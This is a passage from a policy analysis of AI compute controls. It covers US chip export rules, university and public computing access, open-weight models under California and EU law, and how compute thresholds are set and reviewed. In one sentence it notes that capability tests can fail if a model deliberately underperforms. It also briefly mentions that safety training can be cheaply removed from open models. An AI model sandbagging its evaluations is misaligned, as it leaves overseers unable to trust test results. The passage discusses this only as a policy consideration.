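| November rule on data centres | More than 12 million TPP for restricted companies | One-twelfth of the threshold |
| November rule on exports to Malaysia and four other countries | The first advanced AI chip | Group would need a licence to import one server of its own |
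| MIRI's draft treaty | More than 16 H100s | Four times the limit |

Ordinary academic work falls far below the thresholds in the first two rules. Chen and colleagues found that the median 2025 paper with usable figures reported hardware totalling about 20,000 TPP, slightly more than one H100 and about a six-hundredth of the data-centre threshold.

Even a whole university usually has less computing power than the threshold. *Institutional Research Computing Capabilities in Australia* (2025) reports an average of 355 GPUs for every 1,000 active users, mainly Nvidia's older A100s. If all 355 were A100s, they would total about 1.8 million TPP, or 15% of the threshold.

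A rule with a high threshold therefore poses little direct risk to universities, while one that applies from the first chip poses much more.

### The small-order exemption

The AI Diffusion Rule's licence exemption for small orders would have covered almost every university. Its limit was 26.9 million TPP a year for each recipient, or about 1,700 H100s, enough for 26 clusters the size of the university group's. According to *New BIS License Type C75*, an official notice to exporters, the exemption didn't cover sales through distributors, and recipients had to tell BIS when they reached the limit. In *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the White House predicted that the "overwhelming majority" of orders would qualify, especially those from universities, medical institutions and research organisations.

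Holland & Knight reports that BIS removed the exemption in November along with the rest of the rule. BIS had never enforced the rule, so what universities lost depends on where they are.

Universities in India and Poland lost nothing when the exemption ended, because the licence requirement ended too. In Malaysia and the other four newly restricted countries, universities needed no licence in practice until November and now need one for any advanced AI chip, unless another exception applies. American companies are exempt, but Monash University's Malaysian campus seems to need a licence because its parent is Australian. The exemption may also have helped universities in countries that already faced licence requirements before 2025, though cautious exporters might not have relied on a rule that officials had promised to scrap.

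BIS had a good reason not to keep the exemption at its old size. The old exemption allowed each recipient more than twice the computing that the November rule treats as significant, so ten shell companies could have collected 17,000 H100s. But a university is much harder to fake than a trading company. An exemption of 2 million TPP a year for each recognised university would cover 126 H100s, and a smuggler would need seven fake universities to pass the November threshold. BIS is taking comments until 19 January, so universities can still ask for a similar exemption.

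### Research partners, students and cloud contracts

The university group rents its chips, so it doesn't need a licence of its own. The November rule could still affect it through its provider.

Suppose the Malaysian provider keeps its Chinese-owned start-up as a customer by cutting it to 757 H100s, one fewer than would pass the threshold. The university group then agrees to help a Chinese university train a model and uses a single chip for it. The rule also covers customers of customers, so the provider now needs a licence if the Chinese university counts as a restricted company and WilmerHale is right that the provider must add up all restricted access.

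It is unclear whether a Chinese university counts. The rule's summary refers to "companies", but its background section refers to any "entity" headquartered in a listed country, which would naturally include a university. BIS could settle this with one sentence in the final rule.

A Chinese doctoral student at a Malaysian university isn't a restricted customer. But the provider can't easily tell whether she is training a model for her thesis or for a laboratory in Wuhan where she has a second supervisor. The provider's easiest way to avoid breaking the rule is to forbid any joint work with Chinese institutions, which would stop far more research than the rule does.

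A provider can do this through the sort of contract Katten recommends, which bans resale and allows audits. A nervous provider might treat an account for a visiting Chinese researcher as resale. An audit could expose unpublished results or patient data, which the university may have promised to keep private. The group rents about 2% of the chips the provider rents out, so it has little power to get a clause changed. A fairer contract would limit the audit to the names of research partners and let the university's research office sign a statement about them.

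### Chinese universities

Chinese universities face the strictest controls. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* describes May 2026 guidance in which BIS confirmed that its 2023 licence requirement for organisations headquartered in China applies wherever they are located. The requirement seems to cover Xiamen University's campus in Malaysia. Nearby universities could buy the same chips freely until last month.

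A Chinese university can apply to buy chips such as the H200 for use in China under the January 2026 policy. The policy requires buyers to screen remote users, so a university that wanted to share its cluster would have to check who the other users were.

These controls haven't stopped Chinese universities from publishing. Hao and colleagues found that the United States and China published the most papers on foundation models between 2022 and 2024, and that Tsinghua University in Beijing published more than any other university. But this doesn't show what Chinese researchers would have done with better chips. A typical paper needs only four GPUs, so the controls would mostly affect a small number of large projects, and the effect would barely show in a count of papers.

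A researcher could look for the effect by comparing the hardware reported in Chinese papers with that in papers from another country, before and after October 2022. But authors choose whether to report their chips, and Chen and colleagues could find both the model and the number of GPUs in only 38.5% of papers. A group with smuggled chips has a strong reason not to report them, so the comparison would probably overstate how well the controls had worked.

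It is too early for anyone to have measured the November rule's effect on university research. BIS could help by counting universities separately in any licensing figures it publishes, though these would still leave out joint projects that researchers drop without applying for a license.

### Public computing as a remedy

If universities are short of chips, governments can supply some. The main American scheme is the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which the National Science Foundation (NSF) has run as a pilot since January 2024. NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* lists 13 other federal agencies and 28 private contributors. According to Allen and Taufer, the pilot had supported about 900 research teams and educators after two and a half years.

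NSF reports the number of teams and students more readily than the number of chips, so the scheme's capacity is hard to judge. The cloud company Voltage Park promised NSF a million H100 hours, enough to keep the university group's 64 chips busy for about 21 months. Divided equally among 900 teams, that is about 1,100 hours each, or four chips for less than twelve days. Other contributors add to this, but the computing time that companies promise is finite.

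In September NSF awarded $35 million over five years for a NAIRR operations centre, which the San Diego Supercomputer Center will lead, according to UC San Diego's *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (2026). The money is for coordination and support and can't be spent on hardware, according to the listing in GrantExec's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*. NSF also announced $100 million for up to ten regional hubs, but it expects states, universities, companies and charities to pool resources for the computing itself. NAIRR has no permanent legal status, though senators reintroduced a bill this year to give it one, according to MeriTalk's *NSF Launches Operations Center for National AI Research Resource*.

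Public schemes can also favour universities that are already well equipped. Allen and Taufer report that the most research-intensive universities accounted for about 71% of the users of NSF's shared national computing systems between 2014 and 2023, and roughly three-quarters of the computing time. These universities have staff who write applications and engineers who can run large jobs. A small college may have neither, so free chip-hours would be of little use to it without technical help.

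Britain has its own AI Research Resource. Besiroglu and colleagues also cite BigScience, an open research project that the French public computing agency GENCI supported in 2021 and 2022. BigScience produced a language model with 176 billion parameters, which suggests that public computing can support work far beyond the usual four GPUs if a government concentrates it on one project, though this leaves less for everyone else.

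None of this helps the Malaysian group, because NAIRR serves researchers in the United States, who never needed an export licence. Malaysia could build its own public cluster, but it would need an American licence to import the chips.

### Who chooses the research?

Public computing also lets officials decide which projects get chips. In May 2024, the Department of Energy's *National AI Research Resource Pilot Awards First Round Access to 35 Projects* described the first projects as serving "critical AI priorities", including deepfake detection and AI safety. Two years later, under a different president, NSF described NAIRR as aligned with the White House's AI Action Plan and looked forward to "innovations aligned with national priorities". NSF says the regional hubs are meant to support the Genesis Mission, a White House programme on AI for science.

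The projects look less political than the descriptions. NSF's 2026 examples include a study of how attackers could make AI coding assistants insert malicious code, and a facility for examining what happens inside large language models. Both could embarrass AI companies, some of which may contribute to the scheme. But NSF chose the examples, and they can't show which applications were rejected or why.

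Officials can also steer research without refusing anyone. Allen and Taufer point out that universities often treat grants as a sign of excellence when they decide on promotions, so academics may reasonably pursue what is fundable instead of what they think matters most. A researcher who wants to study how a government uses AI to watch its citizens might therefore never apply. The pressure grows as money gets scarcer, and NSF funded 19% of proposals in the 2025 financial year, down from 26% the year before.

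Governments can limit this power by approving small requests for computing almost automatically. ACCESS, NSF's programme for sharing its national computing systems, already approves small requests quickly and keeps competitive review for large ones, although its current funding ends in 2027. If every qualified team received 1,000 H100 hours, whether or not its topic was a priority, 900 teams would need 900,000 hours, which is less than Voltage Park alone promised.

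## Check the effect on open-source and open-weight models

Outside researchers can examine a model closely only if its developer gives them a copy. The developer of an open-weight model gives everyone a copy by publishing its trained parameters, or weights. Compute controls are poorly suited to such models because the developer trains the model once, in a data centre that an inspector could visit, but afterwards anyone can copy it, change it and run it on much less hardware.

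*The Open-Weight Paradox* puts the training compute of Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, at about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. The Malaysian provider's 4,000 chips would need about a year to do that much computing at 30% of peak speed. A single server with eight of those chips can run the trained model.

A regulator can still watch the training run, but has to act before the developer publishes the model. Lawmakers who want to go further must decide who is responsible for copies that other people have changed.

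### SB 1047 and the shutdown duty

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a California state senator, introduced SB 1047. The final bill mainly covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP at a cost of over $100 million. It would have required their developers to be able to shut a model down completely and to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harm", such as mass deaths from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure.

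Supporters of open models objected that developers cannot shut down copies on other people's computers. Early versions of the bill defined shutdown to include copies and modified versions, so critics feared that the requirement would effectively ban publishing open models. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, wrote in Fortune in August 2024 that programmers would hesitate to build on a model that its developer might have to switch off.

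By then Wiener had already limited the duty to copies the developer controlled and shifted responsibility for heavily modified models. In the final bill, anyone who spent more than $10 million fine-tuning a covered model (training it further on new data) with at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP became responsible for the result. At the $2 an hour assumed earlier, that much computing would cost about $56 million, so another company could have spent $40 million changing a model while the original developer still owed a duty of care over it.

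That duty remained in dispute. Fine-tuning can remove a model's safeguards, often cheaply, so opponents argued that no developer could vouch for the safety of a published model and that company lawyers would stop releases. Supporters replied that the bill prohibited a release only if the risk of critical harm was unreasonable, and that harm from information anyone could find elsewhere didn't count as critical harm.

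The bill was meant to stop the release of models that could help someone kill thousands of people and whose safeguards can be removed cheaply. The objection is stronger for models that are probably safe. A developer would have had to guess what a court would later consider reasonable, and the easiest way to avoid that would have been not to release the model.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, mainly because it singled out the largest and most expensive models when smaller, specialised ones might be as dangerous. A year later he signed its successor, SB 53, which applies to developers who train models with more than 10^26 FLOP. They must publish safety information and report serious incidents to the state, and those with over $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. Open-weight developers can comply, because SB 53 doesn't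 require a shutdown capability or make developers responsible for other people's modifications, and its security provisions concern unreleased weights. But if someone else removes a model's safeguards on a modest budget, the law requires neither that person nor the developer to deal with the result.

### The European exemption

Open-source licences let anyone use, change and share a model. Many open-weight models have tighter terms, and only models with open-source licences qualify for the exemption in the EU's AI Act. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, developers of exempt models needn't keep technical documentation for the authorities, write documentation for companies that build on the model, or appoint a representative in the EU if they are based elsewhere. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data.

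Developers can easily lose the exemption. According to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*, a developer who lets hobbyists use a model free but charges businesses doesn't qualify. Collecting users' personal data in return for access also counts as payment, unless the developer uses the data only for security. A small company that funds its open models by charging its largest users would therefore have to do the paperwork.

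The exemption also ends when training passes 10^25 FLOP, because the Act then presumes that the model poses "systemic risk". Whether or not the model is open, its developer must test it, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. These duties make sense before the weights are published, but afterwards protecting them against theft serves no purpose because anyone can download them, and the developer can't see most of the incidents.

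In its guidelines, the European Commission (2025) tells developers to estimate the computing power they will use before the main training run begins, and to notify it within two weeks if they expect to pass the threshold. A developer can argue that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones, but it bears the burden of proof and has to comply in the meantime. The Commission must hear the developer before rejecting this argument and must give reasons. The developer can't cite its safeguards as grounds for an exemption, which is sensible for open models because users can remove the safeguards.

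The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, but only if it concludes that the model's capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. So staying below the threshold doesn't guarantee that a modest open-source project will avoid the designation.

### When changing a model brings legal duties

Under the European Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies another developer's model becomes responsible for it if the modification uses more than a third of the computing that trained the original. If the modifier can't find out the original figure, the cutoff is instead a third of the relevant legal threshold, which is 10^25 FLOP for systemic-risk models and 10^23 FLOP for other general-purpose models, according to WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025).

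The table applies the rule to the Malaysian provider's customers, using all their chips at 30% of peak speed.

| Model they modify | Limit (FLOP) | University group (64 chips) | Start-up (800 chips) | US developer (2,000 chips) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 1.3 × 10^25 | 21 years | 617 days | 247 days |
| Systemic-risk model, computing unknown | 3.3 × 10^24 | 5.6 years | 162 days | 65 days |
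| Other general-purpose model, computing unknown | 3.3 × 10^22 | 20 days | 39 hours | 16 hours |

For a model as large as Llama, the limit is so high that hardly any fine-tuning reaches it. But the university group could reach the limit in the last row in under three weeks, because the original developer kept its training compute secret. Developers' secrecy therefore makes the rule stricter for the people who build on their work. The consequences are mild, since a modifier has to document only its own changes and data. The Act also covers only models supplied in the course of a commercial activity, which excludes much university work.

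Taking over a systemic-risk model is much harder. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* says that the modifier must then meet all the systemic-risk duties and notify the Commission.

Computing power is a poor measure of how dangerous a change to a model is. Someone who removes a model's refusal to discuss weapons may need only a tiny fraction of the computing power used to train it, so the one-third rule doesn't make him responsible, while a company that spends months teaching a model Malay could exceed the limit. The Commission acknowledges that its guidelines aren't binding, so the EU's Court of Justice could draw the line elsewhere. The rule is still a good way to protect ordinary fine-tuning. Holding someone who removes safeguards responsible would take a law against what he does with the modified model.

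### Export control of model weights

The AI Diffusion Rule would have controlled models as well as chips. It would have required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with 10^26 or more operations, with later fine-tuning counted towards the total, according to Faegre Drinker's *U.S. Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025). No model had reached that threshold in January 2025, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted. The rule would also have covered models trained abroad on American-controlled chips.

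The rule exempted open-weight models. According to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025), it also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open one. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that the best open models have trailed the best closed ones by about four months since January 2026. If BIS had measured power in a similar way, the second exemption would have ended the licence requirement for a new closed model after only about four months, when an open one overtook it.

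If an American company had asked to install a controlled model at a Polish bank, officials would have refused by default, because Poland wasn't one of the 18 close allies. Oddly, the company could have published the same weights for the whole world, China included, without asking anyone. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) made the same distinction for approved data centres. They needed permission to fine-tune a controlled model with more than 25% of its original training operations, but none of their conditions applied to "intentional publication" of weights, data or code.

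In a December 2024 draft quoted in Transformer's *New AI export controls have leaked* (2025), officials justified this by arguing that the best open models were weaker than the best closed ones and that the benefits of open models "currently outweigh the risks". Earlier in 2024 NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, had advised the government to monitor open models and keep the option of restricting future ones. According to the advocacy group Public Knowledge, the agency's report found too little evidence to justify restrictions at that time.

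The control might even have helped open models. Harithas (2025) warned that countries in the rule's middle group could use open models as an "escape hatch" from American licensing. This is plausible, but nobody could test it because officials never enforced the rule. Holland & Knight confirms that BIS's repeal of the rule in November 2026 also removed the control on weights.

The rule that replaced it also covers customers who supply models to restricted companies, which creates a new problem for open models. Suppose the large US developer trains a model in Malaysia and publishes the weights, and a company in Shenzhen downloads them. American export rules have traditionally not covered published software, but here BIS is controlling the chips, not the model. If publishing counts as supplying, the developer's 2,000 chips would exceed the 12 million TPP threshold, and the provider would need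 a licence because its customer published the weights. BIS probably didn't intend this, and could say so in the final rule.

### Training spread over many small sites

Open-source developers also experiment with training one model on computers in many places. In late 2024 Prime Intellect, an American company, trained a model with 10 billion parameters on machines that 30 contributors supplied. The training used at most 14 groups of eight H100s at once, spread over three continents.

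The amount of computing in such a run is roughly

FLOP = 6 × parameters × tokens

where tokens are the fragments of text the model learns from. With a trillion tokens, this gives 6 × 10^22 FLOP, less than a hundredth of the EU's systemic-risk threshold. The project shows that the method works on a small scale, but frontier training needs far more communication between chips.

A regulator may worry that someone will use the method to hide a large run, and so may treat many small, connected jobs as suspicious. That would mostly catch open projects, because they recruit contributors publicly and publish their code, while a developer trying to hide a run would disguise the connections. It could also flag a university group's ordinary experiments, which look much the same.

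The November rule adds up chips across linked data centres. Under it, Prime Intellect's 112 chips total about 1.8 million TPP, or 15% of the threshold, so even a restricted company could have used them all. A pool seven times larger would cross the threshold if it served such a company, but possibly no contributor would know the total.

European law would usually put the burden on the project's organiser, because the Commission's guidelines usually treat the coordinator of a collaboration as the model's provider. That coordinator may be a single doctoral student. A training run twice the size of Prime Intellect's would exceed 10^23 FLOP, the level above which the Commission generally regards a language model as general-purpose. Regulators could avoid most of this harm by accepting a project's published records of its computing and monitoring closely only the pools large enough to matter.

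### Outside scrutiny, and models nobody can recall

Howard fears that a few companies will have full models while everyone else gets a chat window. That is one reason to protect open release, and research is another. CSET's *The Use of Open Models in Research* found that, of the studies it assessed, most that fine-tuned a model or examined its internal workings needed the weights. Researchers can test a closed model by asking it questions, but they have to rely on the company for nearly all other information about it.

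But a developer can't take back a model after publishing its weights. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on users who hadn't yet received them. The attacks cost about $1,000 each and succeeded against six releases. The owner of a closed model could close an attacker's account, but Z.ai can't do anything about copies that other people have downloaded.

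The example doesn't settle the argument, because software makers can shorten the delay between publishing a fix and delivering it. Epoch also found that GLM-5.3 performed about as well on hacking tasks as the best closed models had six or seven months earlier, so defenders with access to those closed models had some warning.

A developer can reduce the risk by testing how dangerous its model can be made before publishing it. OpenAI's *gpt-oss* describes how the company fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b to be dangerous in biology, chemistry and hacking, and concluded that even then the model didn't reach the level OpenAI calls "High". OpenAI also found that existing open models came close to matching the altered version in most of its biology tests, so the release would add little risk.

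Such tests are much better evidence about an open model than a count of FLOP, and regulators could use a compute threshold to decide who has to run them. But OpenAI was judging its own product, and somebody may later find a better way to fine-tune it. The comparison with existing models is also a weak safeguard over time. If each new model is only slightly more dangerous than the last, every release can pass without anyone deciding whether to accept the total increase.

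### Have developers held models back?

Some developers have kept open models out of Europe, though compute thresholds don't seem to be the main reason. In 2024 Meta's licence for Llama 3.2 withheld its image-reading models from people and companies based in the EU. The ban covered a model with only 11 billion parameters as well as one with 90 billion, and Meta had blamed uncertainty over European data-protection law. The Chinese company Tencent has excluded the EU, Britain and South Korea from licences for its Hunyuan models, but Britain has no compute threshold, so a threshold can't explain its exclusion. Meta has also refused to sign the EU's code of practice for AI developers, but the code is voluntary and Meta can refuse to sign it without withholding a model.

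Such exclusions can move the burden to smaller companies. Under the Commission's guidelines, a developer outside the EU who clearly bars a model from the European market isn't treated as its provider there. If a German start-up then builds the model into a product for European customers, the start-up becomes the provider. If the model was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, the start-up would presumably take on the systemic-risk duties too.

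If regulation were discouraging open developers, open models would fall further behind closed ones. Epoch estimated in October 2025 that they trailed by about three months on average, and in May 2026 by about four. A change of one month could easily have other causes, and the Commission couldn't fine AI developers until August 2026, after both estimates.

A better test would look at models near the threshold. If the European duties discourage open release, unusually many open-weight models should be trained with just under 10^25 FLOP. Closed models should cluster there less, because crossing the threshold brings them the same systemic-risk duties but doesn't lose them an exemption. Researchers would need reliable figures for training compute, which many developers don't publish. The Commission already receives estimates from developers above the threshold, and it could ask those just below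 it for theirs.

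## Set the scope: which chips, how much computing, for how long

A developer who trains with just under 10^25 FLOP to avoid the EU's duties is reacting to a number that dates from 2023. Whoever picks such a number decides which harmless people a control will burden and which dangers it will miss. Sastry and colleagues propose five safeguards for anyone designing a compute control:

1. Leave out small-scale AI computing and all non-AI computing.
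2. Use practices and technology that protect privacy.
3. Use compute controls only against harms that justify acting in advance.
4. Review the controlled chips and the thresholds often.
5. Write legal limits and fair procedures into every control.

Privacy depends largely on verification technology, and legal limits need courts and inspectors. The other three safeguards set a control's scope by defining whom it covers, which harms justify it and how long it lasts.

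### Leaving out small users

Most of the harms of compute governance would be far worse if it applied to every computer. O'Gara and colleagues add that a narrow scope is also more practical. Only a handful of developers work at the frontier, typically training on more than 100,000 H100s, so a regulator can get to know all of them, which would be impossible with every start-up and laboratory that uses an AI chip.

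A narrow scope leaves some dangers uncontrolled. Sastry and colleagues cite researchers who removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 Chat for $200 on a single chip. Controls aimed at data centres would not have detected this work, and detecting it would have required monitoring nearly everyone.

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 tried to cover one of these dangers. Besides its general threshold of 10^26 FLOP, it set one of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA. At 30% of peak speed, the university group's 64 H100s would reach 10^23 in two months, which would cost about $187,000 at $2 per chip-hour. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) leaves open whether such thresholds are a good idea, because specialised biological tools depend more on good data than on computing power and need about 100 times less computing than general models. A low threshold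 for one field can therefore subject universities to a control that was meant to exempt them. That might be worth it for engineered diseases if the group only had to file a report.

### Four ways to draw the line

The order also required companies to report any cluster in a single data centre that could do more than 10^20 operations a second and had a network faster than 100 gigabits a second. Reaching that speed takes about 101,000 H100s, counting 16-bit operations, or 25 times as many as the Malaysian provider has. At 30% of peak speed, such a cluster would finish a 10^26 run in 39 days. A cluster half the size would fall below the cluster threshold and finish the run in 77 days, so the order needed the training threshold too.

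| What the line measures | Example | Harmless users it catches | Dangers it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of chip | US licences for AI chips sent to Malaysia | A hospital buying one server | Gaming chips linked together |
| Size of cluster | 10^20 operations a second | A data centre shared by thousands of small customers | A smaller cluster that runs for longer, or several at different sites |
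| Training FLOP | The EU's 10^25 | Developers of large models with no dangerous skills | Small specialised models and cheap fine-tuning |
| A customer's total use | 12 million TPP in the November rule | A company that only runs a chatbot | A customer who rents from several unconnected providers |

O'Gara and colleagues report that some customers have bought large numbers of gaming chips and connected them for AI training, against Nvidia's terms of service. This may be cheaper and can avoid export controls. A regulator would do better to count large clusters of any chip than to control every gaming chip, because controlling them all would affect millions of people who play games.

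The November rule limits how much computing power a customer can use at once, but not for how long. A restricted company could use 757 H100s indefinitely without crossing the limit, yet reach 10^25 FLOP in about 17 months. Under Egan and Heim's scheme, as Ansari describes it, providers would add up each customer's chip-hours and raise a warning at set fractions of the threshold, which would catch this company. Running a busy chatbot would trigger the same warning, so the provider should respond by asking the customer about its use.

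*Training Compute Thresholds* concludes from such mistakes that the cruder a measure is, the lighter the duties that depend on it should be. A FLOP count is useful because the developer knows it before training starts and others can check it. Tests of what a model can do come later, cost more, and can fail if the developer or the model deliberately underperforms. So the count should determine who must report and run tests, and the test results should determine who needs expensive precautions. The EU's AI Act roughly follows this order, but MIRI's draft treaty would ban a training run based on its FLOP count alone.

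### What it costs to reach a threshold

Sastry and colleagues defended the executive order's scope by saying that 10^26 operations would cost at least $100 million to rent, which only a large company could afford. Their footnote actually gives the cost of 2 × 10^25 FLOP, the estimate for GPT-4, which is a fifth as much computing. The sum is

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak speed × share of peak achieved × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

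If an H100 has a peak speed of 990 trillion operations a second and runs at 30% of that, it does about 1.07 × 10^18 FLOP an hour, at an assumed cost of $5.60.

| Training run | H100-hours | Cost at $5.60 an hour | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 9.4 million | $52 million | $19 million |
| 2 × 10^25 FLOP | 18.7 million | $105 million | $37 million |
| 10^26 FLOP | 93.5 million | $524 million | $187 million |

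The correct figure for 10^26 is therefore about $520 million at their price. On-demand customers would pay more, because $5.60 was the rate for a three-year commitment. The error made their argument look weaker than it was.

Cheaper computing has since weakened it again. The rent of $2 an hour for an H100 is only an assumption, but at that price a training run of 10^25 operations costs about three times what a typical major university in the less-funded American states spends on computing research in a year. A start-up with a good funding round could afford that, but the university could not. Newer chips may lower the cost further. Nvidia's B300 has about 3.4 times the TPP of an H100, so if it trains models 3.4 times as fast, it is cheaper at any rent below $6.80 an hour. At $5, a run of 10^26 would cost about $137 million. TPP may overstate how well the B300 trains models, though, because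 newer chips get part of their rating from low-precision arithmetic, which suits running models better than training them. All these figures leave out salaries, data and failed attempts.

### When to act before any harm is done

Governments usually let people act and then fine, tax or sue those who cause harm. Sastry and colleagues want compute controls only where that would fail, especially where the harm would be too large for anyone to compensate for afterwards.

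If a company worth $50 million causes $10 million of damage, a court can make it pay the whole sum, so it has a good reason to be careful. If it causes $5 billion of damage, the court can recover at most 1%, so the company has little more reason to prevent this disaster than one a hundredth of the size. A pandemic from an engineered virus could cause damage too large for the company to pay for. *Training Compute Thresholds* proposes dealing with smaller harms, such as biased hiring software and copyright infringement, through rules on how people use AI or rules for general-purpose models of any size.

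The safeguard is weaker than it looks because Sastry and colleagues also accept national security as a reason to act early, and officials can describe almost any export as a security matter. An assessor can ask officials to name the harm and explain why a later penalty wouldn't prevent it. For the November rule, the answers depend on the harm and the buyer. There is a case for acting before a foreign army's suppliers get the chips, because an American court can't effectively punish that army. Disinformation is a weaker reason, since governments can respond to it after it appears.

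Smuggling through a shell company that then disappears also justifies an early check, because nobody is left to fine. But the Malaysian provider has a building, customers and a need for more chips next year, so BIS could punish it later by cutting off its supply. That makes it harder to justify requiring a licence before the provider imports any chips.

### How a fixed line comes to catch more people

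As chips get faster, fewer of them are needed to reach a threshold measured in TPP. Reaching the November rule's threshold of 12 million TPP takes 758 H100s, which fill 95 eight-chip servers, but only 223 B300s, which fill 28. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* counts the roughly 800,000 TPUs (Google's AI chips) that Broadcom shipped in the third quarter of 2026 as equal to 2 million H100s. On that basis, about 300 TPUs would reach the threshold. If chips improved again by as much as they did from the H100 to the B300, a restricted customer with only 64 of them would have 11.8 million TPP, just under the threshold.

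Customers also buy more chips. Epoch estimates that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. A restricted customer whose computing grows at the same rate, starting from a tenth of the threshold, would cross it in

ln 10 ÷ ln 2.5 ≈ 2.5 years

The number of models above the EU's line has grown in a similar way. Epoch AI has identified 33 publicly disclosed models that it estimates took at least 10^25 FLOP to train, and another 22 that it can't rule out. The newest models on the list date from mid-2025, so the number in December 2026 is certainly higher. A dozen developers, including the Saudi oil company Aramco, made the 33. Five of the estimates are between 1.0 and 1.1 × 10^25, and where Epoch has to infer computing from a model's test scores, it is wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. Outsiders therefore often can't tell which side of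 the line a model is on.

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts between 103 and 306 models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 with more than 10^26. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030. Its 2030 projection falls to 61 if investment stalls and rises to 528 if it booms. No known model exceeded the 10^26 threshold in Biden's order when he signed it. Epoch estimates that the first to do so was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, a month after President Trump revoked the order.

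A computing threshold isn't necessarily too low just because it covers many models. Cheaper chips let more people train a model of a given size without making that model safer. Better algorithms make a model of that size more capable, which is a reason to lower the threshold, but doing so would burden start-ups and academics and bring the wider surveillance that critics fear. Better defences are a reason to raise it. These effects don't exactly offset each other, so someone has to keep reviewing the threshold.

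### Review, indexing and expiry

The AI Act's threshold is still 10^25, although the Act tells the European Commission to change it when necessary to keep it in line with the state of the art. The Commission's research arm published studies covering the threshold in October 2025, according to MLex's *EU publishes studies on AI models' capabilities, categorization, risk evaluation* (2025). Ansari cites a proposal to raise it to 10^26 and review it periodically. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April that experts and EU governments had urged an update and that the Commission hadn't committed to one. The EU amended the Act in July but kept the rules for general-purpose models on their original timetable, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

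A duty to act "when necessary" is weak if the regulator also decides when that is. Sastry and colleagues want a review, at least once a year, of the chips, the threshold, the methods of detecting violations and whether the control is working. They point to the American programme for dangerous pathogens, which by law must review its list at least every two years. *Training Compute Thresholds* recommends checking the threshold every couple of months. Officials can carry out any of these reviews without changing the threshold, so it also matters what happens if they do nothing.

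Lawmakers could tie the threshold to the largest training run so far, for example by setting it at a tenth of that run's compute, so that it rises automatically as runs grow. Kumar and Manning expect a threshold tied to the largest run to cover a steady 14 to 16 models a year. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* already uses a similar moving threshold, calling a model "frontier" if it was among the ten largest by training compute when it was released. Its fixed threshold for "large-scale" models, 10^23 FLOP, covered at least 324 models by May 2025.

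Indexing the threshold to the largest training run keeps the regulator's workload steady, but a model doesn't become safe because someone trains a bigger one. Epoch estimates that Grok-3 took 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, so a threshold at a tenth of that would have covered GPT-4.5, which took about 6.4 × 10^25. If the largest run then grew 4.6 times in a year, as the trend suggests, a new model the size of GPT-4.5 would be exempt twelve months later. A company that got ten times ahead of everyone else would exempt all its rivals. The regulator would also need to know the size of the largest run, which its developer may keep secret, and the public couldn't check the threshold.

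Another answer is an expiry date, after which the control ends unless officials or lawmakers renew it. This would have helped with the AI Diffusion Rule, which stayed on the books for eighteen months after officials stopped defending it. National Law Review's summary of the November rule mentions no expiry date and no formula for raising the 12 million TPP figure. With an expiry date, though, a deadlocked legislature can let a good control lapse by accident, and a company can delay a risky project until the control ends.

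Whether a rule should expire by default depends on which would do more harm, keeping it too long or losing it too early. Reporting a training run of 10^26 operations costs a developer little compared with the run itself, and a gap in reporting could leave the government unaware of the most dangerous projects, so that duty should stay in force until repealed. Requiring a licence even for a single chip burdens hospitals and universities every day, so that requirement should expire unless BIS can show that it works.

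BIS could use trade records to show this. Epoch found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, which is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggling. If the gap closed while honest Malaysian buyers still got their chips, BIS would have a case for renewal. If it stayed open, the licences would be stopping honest buyers instead of smugglers.

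Exemptions can reduce the burden without waiting for a review. Exemptions based on size suit universities, and those based on test results suit developers. *Training Compute Thresholds* proposes letting a company relax its security once it has shown that its model is safe. But it is hard to prove that a model lacks a dangerous skill, so the company should have to repeat the tests when someone finds a better way to draw the skill out.

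### How to tell that the scope is wrong

If a control is too broad, the regulator will see in its own records that nearly every covered model passes its safety tests, officials approve nearly every licence without conditions, and most applicants are small. But the approval rate may be high because the control discourages smugglers from applying, so officials should also ask suppliers which honest customers gave up.

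An over-narrow control is harder to notice, since the regulator hears nothing from people it doesn't cover. It may learn of the problem only from an accident, or from a cluster of models just below the line. To find out earlier, it could ask for volunteers below the threshold and test a sample of their models. If it tests n models and finds no dangerous ability in any of them, it can be about 95% confident that the true share of dangerous models is below

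3 ÷ n

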